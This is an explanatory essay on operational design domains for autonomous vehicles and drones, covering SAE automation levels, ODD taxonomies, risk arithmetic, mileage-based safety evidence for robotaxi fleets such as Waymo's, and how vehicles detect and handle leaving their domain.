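# Restricting the operational design domain as a risk control for autonomous systems

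## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD, or "domain" for short) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an autonomous system, such as the kinds of road, speeds, weather, hours of the day or, for a drone, the airspace. No one vouches for the system outside those conditions. The term comes from automated driving. Companies that ask to run driverless cars base much of their argument for safety on running the cars only in certain places and circumstances. Drone operators make a similar argument about flying only in particular blocks of airspace, and companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models now limit some of those models to particular users and uses.

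*Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' list of approved developers, once showed a fairly narrow domain for Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns. Zoox's cars could run in Foster City and in a part of San Francisco's South of Market district identified by four street names. They could run at any hour, in clear conditions, light rain and fog, at up to 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in San Francisco. WeRide, another developer on the list, could test only in San Jose and Santa Clara, and only in daytime.

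An operational design domain can include roads that a company has lost permission to use. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, filed its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) in California in August. Within the mapped area, the domain covers freeways, city streets and rural roads, at every speed limit, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. Three months later, the state banned Waymo from freeways and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, as Popa reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

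### The definition and the driving levels

Most official definitions derive from J3016, the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It defines the domain as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. The conditions apply jointly, so a car that meets the road and speed conditions is still outside its domain if the weather condition is not met.

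J3016 also defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5. The levels describe how a human and the system divide the driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. A Level 2 system, often called driver assistance, steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task while it is on and is called an automated driving system.

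Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, which is what happens when the system fails or is about to leave its domain. A Level 3 system asks the person in the driver's seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. That person need not watch the road but must be ready to respond. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over. If necessary, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, which may mean parking on the shoulder or stopping in the lane. Some Level 3 systems can do this when there is a clear shoulder, but SAE International says they "cannot guarantee" it. A Level 5 system has no domain limits and can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

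According to SAE International, the levels of driving automation do not rank how good the technology is. It gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. A regulator therefore learns very little from "Level 4" without knowing the domain. Manufacturers may also limit the domain for business reasons such as revenue, so it does not always show the limits of the technology.

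### Filling in a domain

A usable domain needs more detail than a line in a permit list. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), written for the British Standards Institution (BSI) as PAS 1883, is a checklist with three top-level headings. They are scenery (whatever doesn't move), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (whatever moves, including the vehicle itself). The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2023), grew out of this checklist and keeps the same structure. BSI has since rewritten its document as a guide to the international standard, titled *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (BSI, 2025).

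Here is the Zoox entry for San Francisco sorted under those headings.

| Heading | What belongs there | Zoox in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road types and surfaces, lanes, signs, junctions, tunnels, rail crossings, road works | Part of South of Market; nothing on the rest |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, fog, dust, daylight, data and positioning signals | Clear, light rain, fog; day and night |
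| Dynamic elements | Density and type of traffic, pedestrians, animals, the vehicle's own speed | Up to 45 mph; nothing on traffic |

Most of the checklist stays blank, and what a blank means depends on the type of definition. A restrictive definition forbids anything the author leaves out, while a permissive one allows it. OpenODD, an industry format for machine-readable domains, supports both, and a developer can switch between them for each attribute, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025). *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses the restrictive kind for its own format.

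The restrictive kind looks like the better default for controlling risk. If its author forgets to list road works, they fall outside the domain and the car should avoid them. The drawback is that the car should also avoid harmless things that nobody thought to list. Waymo's statement on weather is closer to the permissive kind, since it includes all rain, fog "and other conditions" and then excludes snow and ice.

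Even a written condition can be vague. Khastgir suggests that light rain means less than 2.5 mm an hour, moderate rain up to 7.6 and heavy rain up to 50. But rainfall varies over seconds and over tens of metres, so a threshold means little unless it specifies the period and area of measurement. The rain at the car may be far heavier than the average. Conditions also depend on one another. A system might be fit for 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain, which a plain checklist can't express.

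One of Khastgir's worked examples is a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, in space shared with pedestrians. The organisers allowed wind of up to 15 metres a second, rain of up to 10 mm an hour ("heavy" on Khastgir's scale) and light or moderate snow. They ruled out ice, floods, potholes and loose surfaces, but allowed animals.

### The designed domain and the world the vehicle meets

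None of this determines what the vehicle will encounter. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) uses a separate term, operational domain, for everything in the vehicle's surroundings, including terrain, roads, weather and traffic. The operational design domain is the subset in which engineers designed the particular system to operate safely. Shakeri therefore argues that "ODD taxonomy" is a misnomer, and the table above gives this some support. Its headings describe the world and would be the same for any car. Only the last column is specific to Zoox, and it could change whenever the company fitted a new sensor.

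Shakeri then turns the idea into logic. Each attribute of the world (road type, say) takes a value at a given time *t* and place *(x, y)*. A statement compares an attribute with a permitted value, and so is true or false at that time and place. Shakeri's example is a system for motorways only, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. This becomes three statements:

- S₁: road type = motorway
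- S₂: pedestrian present = false
- S₃: operational speed < 60 km/h

The car is inside its domain at *(t, x, y)* when all three conditions are true. The system fully controls only the speed, since it can always slow the car down, but it can't ensure that there are no pedestrians.

S₂ was stated in words as a condition that pedestrians are prohibited, but its symbols require that no pedestrian is present. If another car breaks down and its driver walks along the hard shoulder, the verbal version keeps the autonomous car inside its domain, so it has to cope with the walker. Under the symbolic version, the autonomous car has just left its domain, and its maker has promised only a fallback. A manufacturer that wrote enough conditions like the symbolic one could exclude nearly every difficult situation from its responsibility.

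*First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), from DGITM, the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, proposes keeping hazards out of the definition. DGITM argues that otherwise a system would be highly automated for some hazards and only partially automated for others, and would hand back control in ways the driver couldn't predict. No driver can be expected to learn which moving objects a given car can and can't handle. On this view, the domain should consist mainly of static road features, plus visibility, and the system must be able to observe every limit itself. DGITM admits that the separation is imperfect, because traffic density and visibility are partly stand-ins for hazards. Keeping hazards out still seems the right principle to start from.

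### Safety cases, drones and other machines

The domain also determines what a developer has to prove. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment, and the domain defines that environment. Khastgir points out that developers can derive their test scenarios from the domain. Skoglund and colleagues see much of its value in replacing an endless range of real-world conditions with a set that assessors can work through. Evidence gathered for one city may be irrelevant to another.

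For a drone, the nearest equivalent is the operational volume, the block of airspace in which a flight is authorised, including a margin for correcting deviations. Operators add a buffer on the ground below, where a stray drone should come down. The concept of an operational design domain has also spread to farming and mining. Felske and colleagues observe that a farm machine drives while doing another job, such as threshing, and that each task has its own limits.

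### Three ways out of the domain

Any operation outside the domain is a breach. It can come about through the user, through the system or through a change in conditions.

A user can breach the domain by switching the system on outside it, for example by using a motorway feature on a country road with crossings. Under SAE International's definitions, Level 3 and Level 4 systems should not start outside their domain. The definitions of Levels 1 and 2 don't include this requirement, so a carmaker can correctly call a product Level 2 even if drivers can switch it on anywhere. Khastgir recommended the same restriction for driver assistance features, so that drivers cannot activate them when their conditions are not met.

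The system can also leave its domain by itself, for example if a positioning error carries a car past the edge of its mapped area or a fault sends a drone out of its volume. Some departures are intentional. J3016 allows an automated driving system to operate outside its domain for a while during a fallback, which makes sense if the nearest safe place to stop is outside the domain.

A vehicle can also leave its operational design domain because conditions change around it, as when rain turns to snow or lane markings disappear. The moment of exit can also be unclear. SAE International describes a Level 3 car that needs visible lane lines. When the lines disappear for a short stretch, the car continues by using its map and the vehicle ahead. When they later disappear for longer, it asks the human to take over. J3016 does not count every brief lapse as an exit, and the system determines when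 a lapse is serious enough for a fallback. How well it can do this depends on its monitoring. A fleet operator can also act in advance, and Waymo reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, in certain weather or around certain road features.

### Why avoiding a hazard ranks above coping with it

Safety engineers rank the ways of dealing with a hazard in a hierarchy of controls. From most to least preferred, these are removing the hazard, replacing it with something milder, adding physical and automatic safeguards, setting rules and training people, and providing protective equipment. The measures higher in the ranking depend less on somebody doing the right thing at the time. For example, a guard rail still protects someone who hasn't noticed a warning sign.

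Coping with a hazard also has to work every time the hazard occurs, often in the conditions that make it hardest. A car that drives in snow has to find the edge of the road with cameras while the snow covers both the edge and the cameras. Keeping the car parked when it snows avoids this problem. It also protects against weaknesses in snow that the engineers never discovered, whereas they can only build a coping measure for a problem they have thought of. This is probably the best argument for restricting the domain of a new technology, whose failures nobody has yet catalogued.

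All of this assumes that the vehicle stays within its limits. "Not in snow" could mean a dispatcher who keeps the fleet parked, software that prevents the car from starting, or a sentence in the owner's manual. Parking the fleet removes the hazard, the software is an automatic safeguard, and the sentence in the manual is a rule, which ranks low among risk controls. Two cars with the same written domain can therefore carry quite different risks.

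Avoidance also means that some trips are never made. British safety law uses a test called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", to weigh such losses. American regulators have recently preferred to set conditions first and revise them later. In July 2026 NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, exempted Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi from parts of eight safety standards. In return, Zoox must operate under authorisations, which the agency may expand as the technology matures. Carrier Management (2026) reported that NHTSA will adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles behave and can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

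## How narrower limits reduce risk and the evidence needed to show safety

How far a limit such as "no snow" lowers the risk depends on how much it snows, how badly the system drives in snow, and how often the cars end up in snow anyway. Writing the risk as a sum over conditions keeps these apart:

Risk = sum over all conditions of (*E* × *λ* × *S*)

*E* is exposure, the miles the fleet drives in a condition. *λ* (lambda) is the number of harmful events per mile in that condition, and *S* is their average severity.

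Excluding a condition removes the system's exposure to it but doesn't make the system any better at driving in it. A speed cap also reduces the severity of crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published some evidence on this in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company reports of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The share of crashes that met or might have met that standard was 18% on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less and 44% on roads with limits above 45 mph.

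### A worked example

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles, 90% of them in easy conditions, with 1 serious event per million miles, and 10% in hard conditions, with 50 per million. The easy miles then produce 0.9 events and the hard miles 5. If all events are equally severe, a tenth of the driving causes about 85% of the harm.

| Case | Miles driven | Serious events | Events per million miles |
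|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000,000 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Hard conditions excluded, no breaches | 900,000 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5% of the hard miles still driven | 905,000 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| The same, with the system ten times worse there | 905,000 | 3.4 | 3.76 |

Excluding the hard conditions cuts the rate of harmful events per mile by 83% because the events are concentrated there. If they were spread evenly over all conditions, excluding a tenth of the miles would remove a tenth of the events and leave the rate unchanged.

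A few breaches do limited damage as long as the system drives in the hard conditions as well as it did before. That assumption is optimistic because engineers who rule out a condition usually stop testing and collecting data in it, and software updates can then make the system worse there without anybody noticing. If it becomes ten times worse, the 5,000 miles outside the domain, about half a percent of the driving, cause 2.5 of the 3.4 events.

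After the restriction, the harm from the hard conditions equals the old harm times the share of hard miles still driven times the factor by which harm per hard mile has risen, here 5 × 0.05 × 10 = 2.5. If the fleet still drove 10% of the hard miles, the product would be 5 again, and the fleet would have given up 90,000 miles of service without reducing events. A narrow stated domain is therefore weak evidence of safety without an estimate of how often vehicles leave it.

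A single total can hide a small rise in deaths behind a large fall in scrapes. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of a Swedish research project with Volvo Cars and other firms, describes a quantitative risk norm, which instead sets a strict limit on the acceptable frequency of each class of severity. Engineers then estimate how much each type of incident contributes to each class. Collisions with pedestrians, for example, count toward several classes because some kill and others cause light injuries. Warg prefers to classify incidents because nobody can list every traffic situation in advance, whereas a list of incident types can be complete by definition. Engineers still have to estimate how often each type occurs, which requires knowing how the system performs across the conditions it will meet.

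### How many miles it takes

A developer has to infer the event rate from driving. The simplest case is a fleet that has had no serious events. If events occur independently at a constant rate *λ* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is *e* to the power −*λn*. This probability falls to 5% when *λn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would make the fleet's record less than 5% likely, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. A million miles without a serious event therefore supports a claim of fewer than 3 events per million miles, but no lower rate at that confidence level.

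*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this rule to American road deaths, which then occurred at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would have needed about twelve and a half years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before the cars went on sale.

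The figure is now mostly of historical interest, since Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The national death rate was also never quite the right comparison for a robotaxi, because it includes rural highways and Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they give usable evidence sooner. Waymo's published rates round to zero serious-injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and the company reports a 100% reduction compared with human drivers in each city. The zero-event bound shows how high the true rate in each city could plausibly still be.

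| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human benchmark per million miles | Upper limit from a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The upper limit of the confidence interval for Waymo's crash rate is far below the human rate in Los Angeles, just below it in Austin and above it in Atlanta. The Atlanta limit is above the human rate because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, and a driver with the human crash rate would have none about 15% of the time. Waymo publishes confidence intervals with its figures, and the figures should be read with them. It also marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, so a count of zero could still change.

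Restricting the domain reduces the miles a developer needs because there are fewer conditions to cover. To show an event rate below 1 per million miles in each condition separately, the developer needs 3 million event-free miles in each. If snow makes up 1% of the fleet's driving, the fleet has to drive 300 million miles in ordinary service to collect 3 million in snow. Excluding snow removes this requirement. The reduction is greatest for rare conditions, where data is hardest to get.

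These distances are also minimums. A fleet whose true event rate is half the limit being tested has only a 22% chance of completing the required miles without an event, and one event raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

### Why the evidence doesn't carry over

The bound holds only if future miles resemble past ones. A fleet that has never driven in snow has *n* = 0 for snow, so 3/*n* sets no limit there, even after another hundred million dry miles.

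Insurers face a milder version of the problem whenever a robotaxi company enters a new city, since they have to quote a price before the cars have any record there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats this with credibility theory, the actuary's method for blending a customer's own record with the average of a larger group. In its basic form:

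Estimate = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × group average

*Z*, the weight given to local evidence, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of experience. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes and about 116 million matching miles from four metropolitan areas, three of which accounted for more than 90% of the miles. *Z* was between 0.12 and 0.46, so even for cities where the cars already drive, more than half the weight goes to evidence from elsewhere.

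A new city has no record of its own, so its estimate has to come entirely from other places. Jang gives more weight to places with similar road layouts, land use, pedestrian numbers and human crash rates. Distance is a poor guide to similarity, since downtown Phoenix is in some ways more like downtown Austin than like its own suburbs. But Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities with robotaxis before anyone could detect an advantage from this weighting.

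With the usual statistical settings, Jang's predictions for new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang assumed in advance that cities differ less than those settings allow. The assumption is reasonable, but much of the precision in a forecast for Miami or Boston comes from it.

Evidence from inside the domain can also go out of date. Jang points out that every software release changes the risk abruptly, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly. If an update affects how the car handles junctions, the miles the fleet drove before the update become weaker evidence of its safety there.

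### Matching the human benchmark to the domain

Whether a robotaxi is safer than a human driver depends on which drivers it is compared with and where they drive. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Using the wrong city's benchmark could make robotaxis look safer or less safe than they are, so recent studies try to restrict the human data to the domain in which the cars operate.

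To compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years. They excluded freeways from both the human crashes and the human mileage because the driverless cars did not use freeways at the time. NHTSA required companies to report almost any contact, whereas people often don't report even real crashes. To account for this difference, the researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported, disregarding the cars' expensive sensors and the company's fame.

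IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles and compares them with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places. Smart Cities Dive reported the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's 68% lower. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but over only 555,000 miles, a distance in which an average human driver would have had about two crashes.

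The match is still rough. Teoh and colleagues did not match time of day or vehicle type because the available human mileage can't be split that way. Their human data also covers whole urban areas, although Waymo served only parts of them. Waymo's own method gives a closer match. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and reweights the human crash rate according to where in each city the cars drive most. It also corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. For San Francisco it gives 90% fewer injury crashes. This doesn't contradict the 35% figure, which is for a different outcome and period, but the choice of comparison area probably explains part of the gap.

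Jang also summarises earlier studies by Kusano's team and Di Lillo's team. Di Lillo's team compared insurance claims instead of police records.

| Study | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police records, adjusted for vehicle, road type and underreporting | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | Liability claims, calibrated by zip code | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
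| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Police records, by eleven crash types | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | About 50 million | Police records from the same urban areas and years, without freeways | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police records, reweighted by area, without freeways | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer injury crashes |

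All five rows in the table describe one company's fleet, and the miles they cover overlap. Even Teoh and colleagues, who judged the crashes independently, had to get the mileage from Waymo. The results are strong for this fleet on these streets, but they provide less independent confirmation than five separate studies would.

Most other operators publish no mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types instead. This method can't measure how often the cars crash, but it covers every company that reports to NHTSA. A language model sorted the crash narratives into the federal categories, and Jang compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes, restricted to the same kinds of driving. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless-car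 crashes than of human crashes (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times).

The finding on single-vehicle crashes is better supported than the one on turning crashes. The language model tended to put too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, so correcting its mistakes makes the difference bigger. For turning crashes, Jang could not check the model's accuracy directly, and one of the cross-checks was inconclusive.

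Jang's paper also shows how easily this kind of data can be misread. Tow-aways are an unreliable sign of a serious crash because fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. The files contain 791 crashes in which only the reporting company's vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's was. Empty cars also distort the comparison. About half of the driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it to be hurt, which accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

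Matching the human drivers to the same kinds of street removes the advantage of the restricted domain, so avoiding freeways contributes nothing to the 68%. The figure reflects how well the system drives where it is allowed to drive, and does not show how it would do on freeways, which the comparison excludes for both the system and the human drivers.

### The argument for a confined safety case

Developers can measure crash rates only after the cars are on the road. Before then, they have to argue for safety from design and testing, and show that the argument covers everything the car could meet. Nobody can list everything a car could meet on an open road. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) makes the task finite by confining both the safety case and the testing to the operational design domain.

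One method from the ESPLANADE project starts with a use case, such as a lorry that takes over from its driver once it has reached the motorway. Engineers collect the operating conditions for that use case. Some are internal, such as the top speed or the time a driver needs to take back control. Others are external, and the engineers have to model them from data. If the data is representative, they can argue that the model is complete enough. They then define the domain to include all of these conditions. This keeps it wide enough for the lorry to do its job, and the safety case has to cover only the conditions inside the domain.

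The argument fails if the lorry leaves the domain, so Gyllenhammar and colleagues add four strategies for keeping it there. Warg sets them out as follows:

- Build the limit into the feature. A system that can't exceed 60 km/h needs no check on the road.
- Check the condition before the system accepts the trip and takes control.
- Fix the condition in advance. A boundary on a map would be an example.
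- Measure the condition with sensors during the drive, and react when it is about to change.

How a developer enforces a limit depends on the condition. In Zoox's San Francisco domain, the 45 mph cap could be built into the feature and the edges of South of Market could be fixed on a map, but fog can roll in during a ride, so the car or its operator has to watch for it. Monitoring conditions during a drive is a hard engineering problem. The more limits a developer can settle before the trip, the less the system relies on sensors to detect a change in time.

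Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, break the claim that a system is acceptably safe into twenty goals. Two of these concern the domain directly, requiring that the models behind the car's decisions be valid inside it and that the car stay inside it. Gyllenhammar and colleagues accept that the car will sometimes leave the domain anyway and call this a residual risk "that will always be present", although it should shrink as evidence accumulates.

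It would be better to quantify this risk. In the worked example above, the residual risk came from 5,000 miles, and whether it was tolerable depended on how badly the system drove in them. A developer that limits the expected harm in each class of severity could count the expected harm from exits toward those limits, like any other harm. To do that, it would need to estimate how the system performs outside its domain, which requires at least some testing in the conditions it has decided to avoid.

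### What a written domain leaves out

The whole argument relies on a good description of the domain. Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) call an inadequately defined domain a major safety concern for the entire development process and say the definition must be complete and consistent. Other engineers doubt that anyone can meet that standard.

NHTSA's guidance at the time of Koopman and Fratrik's *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) listed road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". From their work with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects, Koopman and Fratrik found that the list of other constraints could be very long. Their own list includes blue stop signs, special traffic rules for hurricane evacuations, funeral processions, out-of-date maps and insects smashed on a sensor, and they call it "almost certainly incomplete".

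A second concern is that two factors can be dangerous together even if engineers have dealt with each one separately. The number of combinations grows fast, and ten factors with three values each make 59,049 combinations. Even unlikely combinations matter, because in a large fleet they happen regularly to some vehicle. Something that occurs once in 10 million miles would have happened about 27 times in the distance Waymo has driven.

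A restrictive definition, which puts everything unlisted outside the domain, helps less than one might expect. It excludes funeral processions, for example, but if nobody thought of them, nobody built anything to recognise one, and the car drives on without detecting that it has left its domain. Koopman and Fratrik still note that a limited domain spares many vehicles a large part of the list.

Ryan and McDermid (2024) object more fundamentally in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people describe a domain in terms that matter to people, such as rain, fog and road layout. A machine-learning component receives arrays of numbers, and it may be confused by things that such a description can't capture. In one of their examples, an image recognition program labelled street art on a building as a bus. A more serious example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated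 test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The system had repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian. Conversely, fog may be less of a problem for the software than people assume.

If Ryan and McDermid are right, the easy 90% of miles in the example above may contain patches where the rate is far higher than 1 and that no written condition identifies. They recommend probing the trained model to find out where it works, then writing safety measures that account for the gaps, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Each round of retraining can also move the gaps. Their short position paper gives examples but no measurements, so it doesn't establish how common such gaps are in a modern robotaxi.

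Driving on real roads partly addresses both objections. Miles driven inside the domain include its unlisted conditions roughly as often as they really occur, so the zero-event bound holds for the domain as a whole without a complete list. The bound is weak for very rare hazards, and it depends on the software staying much the same.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from data in a different way. They work at the German Aerospace Center and propose to derive the domain itself from recorded operation, with no expert writing it first. Each recorded situation inside the domain becomes a point in a space with one dimension per measured quantity, such as speed, altitude or wind. The method then works in steps:

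1. Each point gets a score function that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
2. For a new situation *x*, the method combines the scores α₁, α₂ and so on from all the points into α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…, which is close to 1 if any point is near.
3. The situation counts as inside the domain if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. Data held back for the purpose sets this threshold, along with a chosen tolerance for wrongly excluding good situations.
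4. If a situation known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks the functions responsible until it no longer does.

If a drone has recorded flights in winds of 4, 5 and 6 metres a second, and the score functions have a width of 1, a wind of 5.5 scores about 0.99, while a wind of 9 scores about 0.01 and falls outside the domain. With more dimensions, the method can capture how conditions depend on one another, such as how safe speed depends on rain. A simple shape drawn around all the data would tend to include combinations that nobody recorded.

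Christensen and colleagues tested this method on artificial problems and on one real aviation case. It should help with combinations of conditions, where Koopman and Fratrik expect trouble. It is less clear that it helps with quantities people forget to measure, because an unrecorded quantity adds no dimension to the space. Someone also has to decide which situations count as inside the domain. Because the method works on physical quantities like wind and speed, it does little to address Ryan and McDermid's point about what confuses the software.

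### Trips that people make anyway

The sum at the start of this section includes only the fleet's own miles. When an operator excludes a condition, many of the trips still take place with someone else driving, and the sum omits the risk of those trips.

In the worked example, the fleet gave up 100,000 hard miles. If people now drive all of them and have 20 serious events per million miles in those conditions, they add 2 events, bringing the total for the fleet and human drivers from 0.9 to 2.9. That is still about half of the original 5.9. But if people had 80 events per million miles there, they would add 8, and the total would rise to 8.9. Excluding the condition would then have made the roads more dangerous, even though the fleet's own rate fell from 5.9 to 1.0 events per million miles.

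Excluding a condition reduces total harm if the system's event rate in that condition is higher than the replacement's event rate multiplied by the share of trips that still happen. The share matters because some people will stay home in a snowstorm, and others will take a train.

Waymo's figures give a rough estimate of how many injury crashes would be added by withdrawing its service from streets where it already drives. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles there and Waymo has 0.67, so each million miles returned to human drivers would add about 3 injury crashes. In San Francisco it would add about 6. This assumes that people would replace the robotaxi mile for mile and drive as safely as the average driver. Robotaxis also drive some miles empty between riders, which private cars would not, so the real increase is probably somewhat smaller. Such corrections seem unlikely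 to cancel a difference of this size.

The same calculation is impossible for conditions that an operator has always excluded. Public records give the human crash rate in snow, but the system's rate is unknown if the operator has never allowed it to drive in snow. Supervised test drives can supply a first estimate, but the supervisor's interventions prevent some crashes that the system would otherwise have had.

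Operators have little reason to measure whether a narrower domain shifts harm to other trips, because avoiding crashes improves their own record and the crashes of people who drive instead don't count against it. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren mention that a definition of safety might include a limit on the transfer of harm, alongside limits on harm overall and in specific situations. A developer that adopted such a limit would have to count the displaced trips before weighing the drawbacks of a narrower domain against the risk.

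## How an automated vehicle detects and handles the edge of its domain

The worked example above showed that even a little driving outside the domain can cause most of a fleet's harm. Automated vehicles keep that driving to a minimum with a map that omits some roads, a few checks before departure, sensors that measure the surroundings, and a plan for stopping. These measures roughly match the four strategies from the ESPLANADE project and apply at different points in a trip.

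An imaginary robotaxi picks up a passenger at dusk in November. Its domain covers city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, day and night, in rain and light fog. The domain excludes freeways, snow and one hilly district.

### Before the car moves

The routing software represents the map as a network of junctions connected by stretches of road, each with attributes such as length, road type and speed limit. The developer deletes every stretch that breaks a condition of the domain, and the software looks for the quickest route over the rest. This is a geofence, which drone makers also use for airspace. It is hard to breach by accident because the software never plans a route over a forbidden road. If a passenger asks to go to the hilly district, the software finds no route, and the app should refuse the trip or offer a drop-off at the edge of the domain.

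A geofence depends on an accurate vehicle position and an accurate map. A service road may run 15 metres from the freeway beside it, and ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by that much between tall buildings. Robotaxis therefore match their sensor readings against a detailed map, and the software should treat losing that match as leaving the domain. Maps also go out of date, sometimes overnight, when a crew closes a lane. Waymo's missed construction zones were a problem of this sort.

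The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains draft rules for heavy autonomous lorries, discusses cases where police or road authorities send a lorry off the freeway on a detour. If the detour lies outside the lorry's domain, the lorry may have to go to a minimal risk condition instead.

Before departure, a dispatcher, or software acting for one, also compares the current and forecast weather with the limits of the domain. For a 40-minute trip, the forecast at the destination matters as much as the rain at the pickup. A private car with a Level 3 feature makes the equivalent check when the driver presses the button to turn the feature on.

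### What a sensor can measure and what software has to infer

Once the car is moving, some conditions are much easier to verify than others.

| Condition | How the system checks it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Road type, speed limit, service area | Map and position | Old map, position error |
| Own speed, light level, rain rate, a dead sensor | Direct measurement | Conditions differ a few metres ahead, sensors drift |
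| Road works, an officer directing traffic, ice, faded lane lines | Inference from camera, lidar and radar data | The software misclassifies or misses them |
| Whether the perception software is making mistakes | Inference from its inputs and internal signals | Nothing on board has the right answer to compare with |

For conditions that a sensor can measure, engineers mostly have to choose thresholds. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a car that parks itself. They started from a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, then identified the conditions that make it more likely and gave each one numerical ranges. In the thickest class of fog, for example, visibility is under 60 metres. During a drive, a Bayesian network, a model that combines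 the probabilities of linked causes, uses live readings to estimate how likely the object detector is to work properly and how uncertain that estimate is.

They also let an algorithm adjust the limits using simulated drives, and the results show why an engineer should check such limits before a car relies on them. One learned rule puts the car outside its domain above about 44 km/h. Another, for otherwise identical conditions, puts it back inside above about 57 km/h if rainfall is at most 18 mm per hour.

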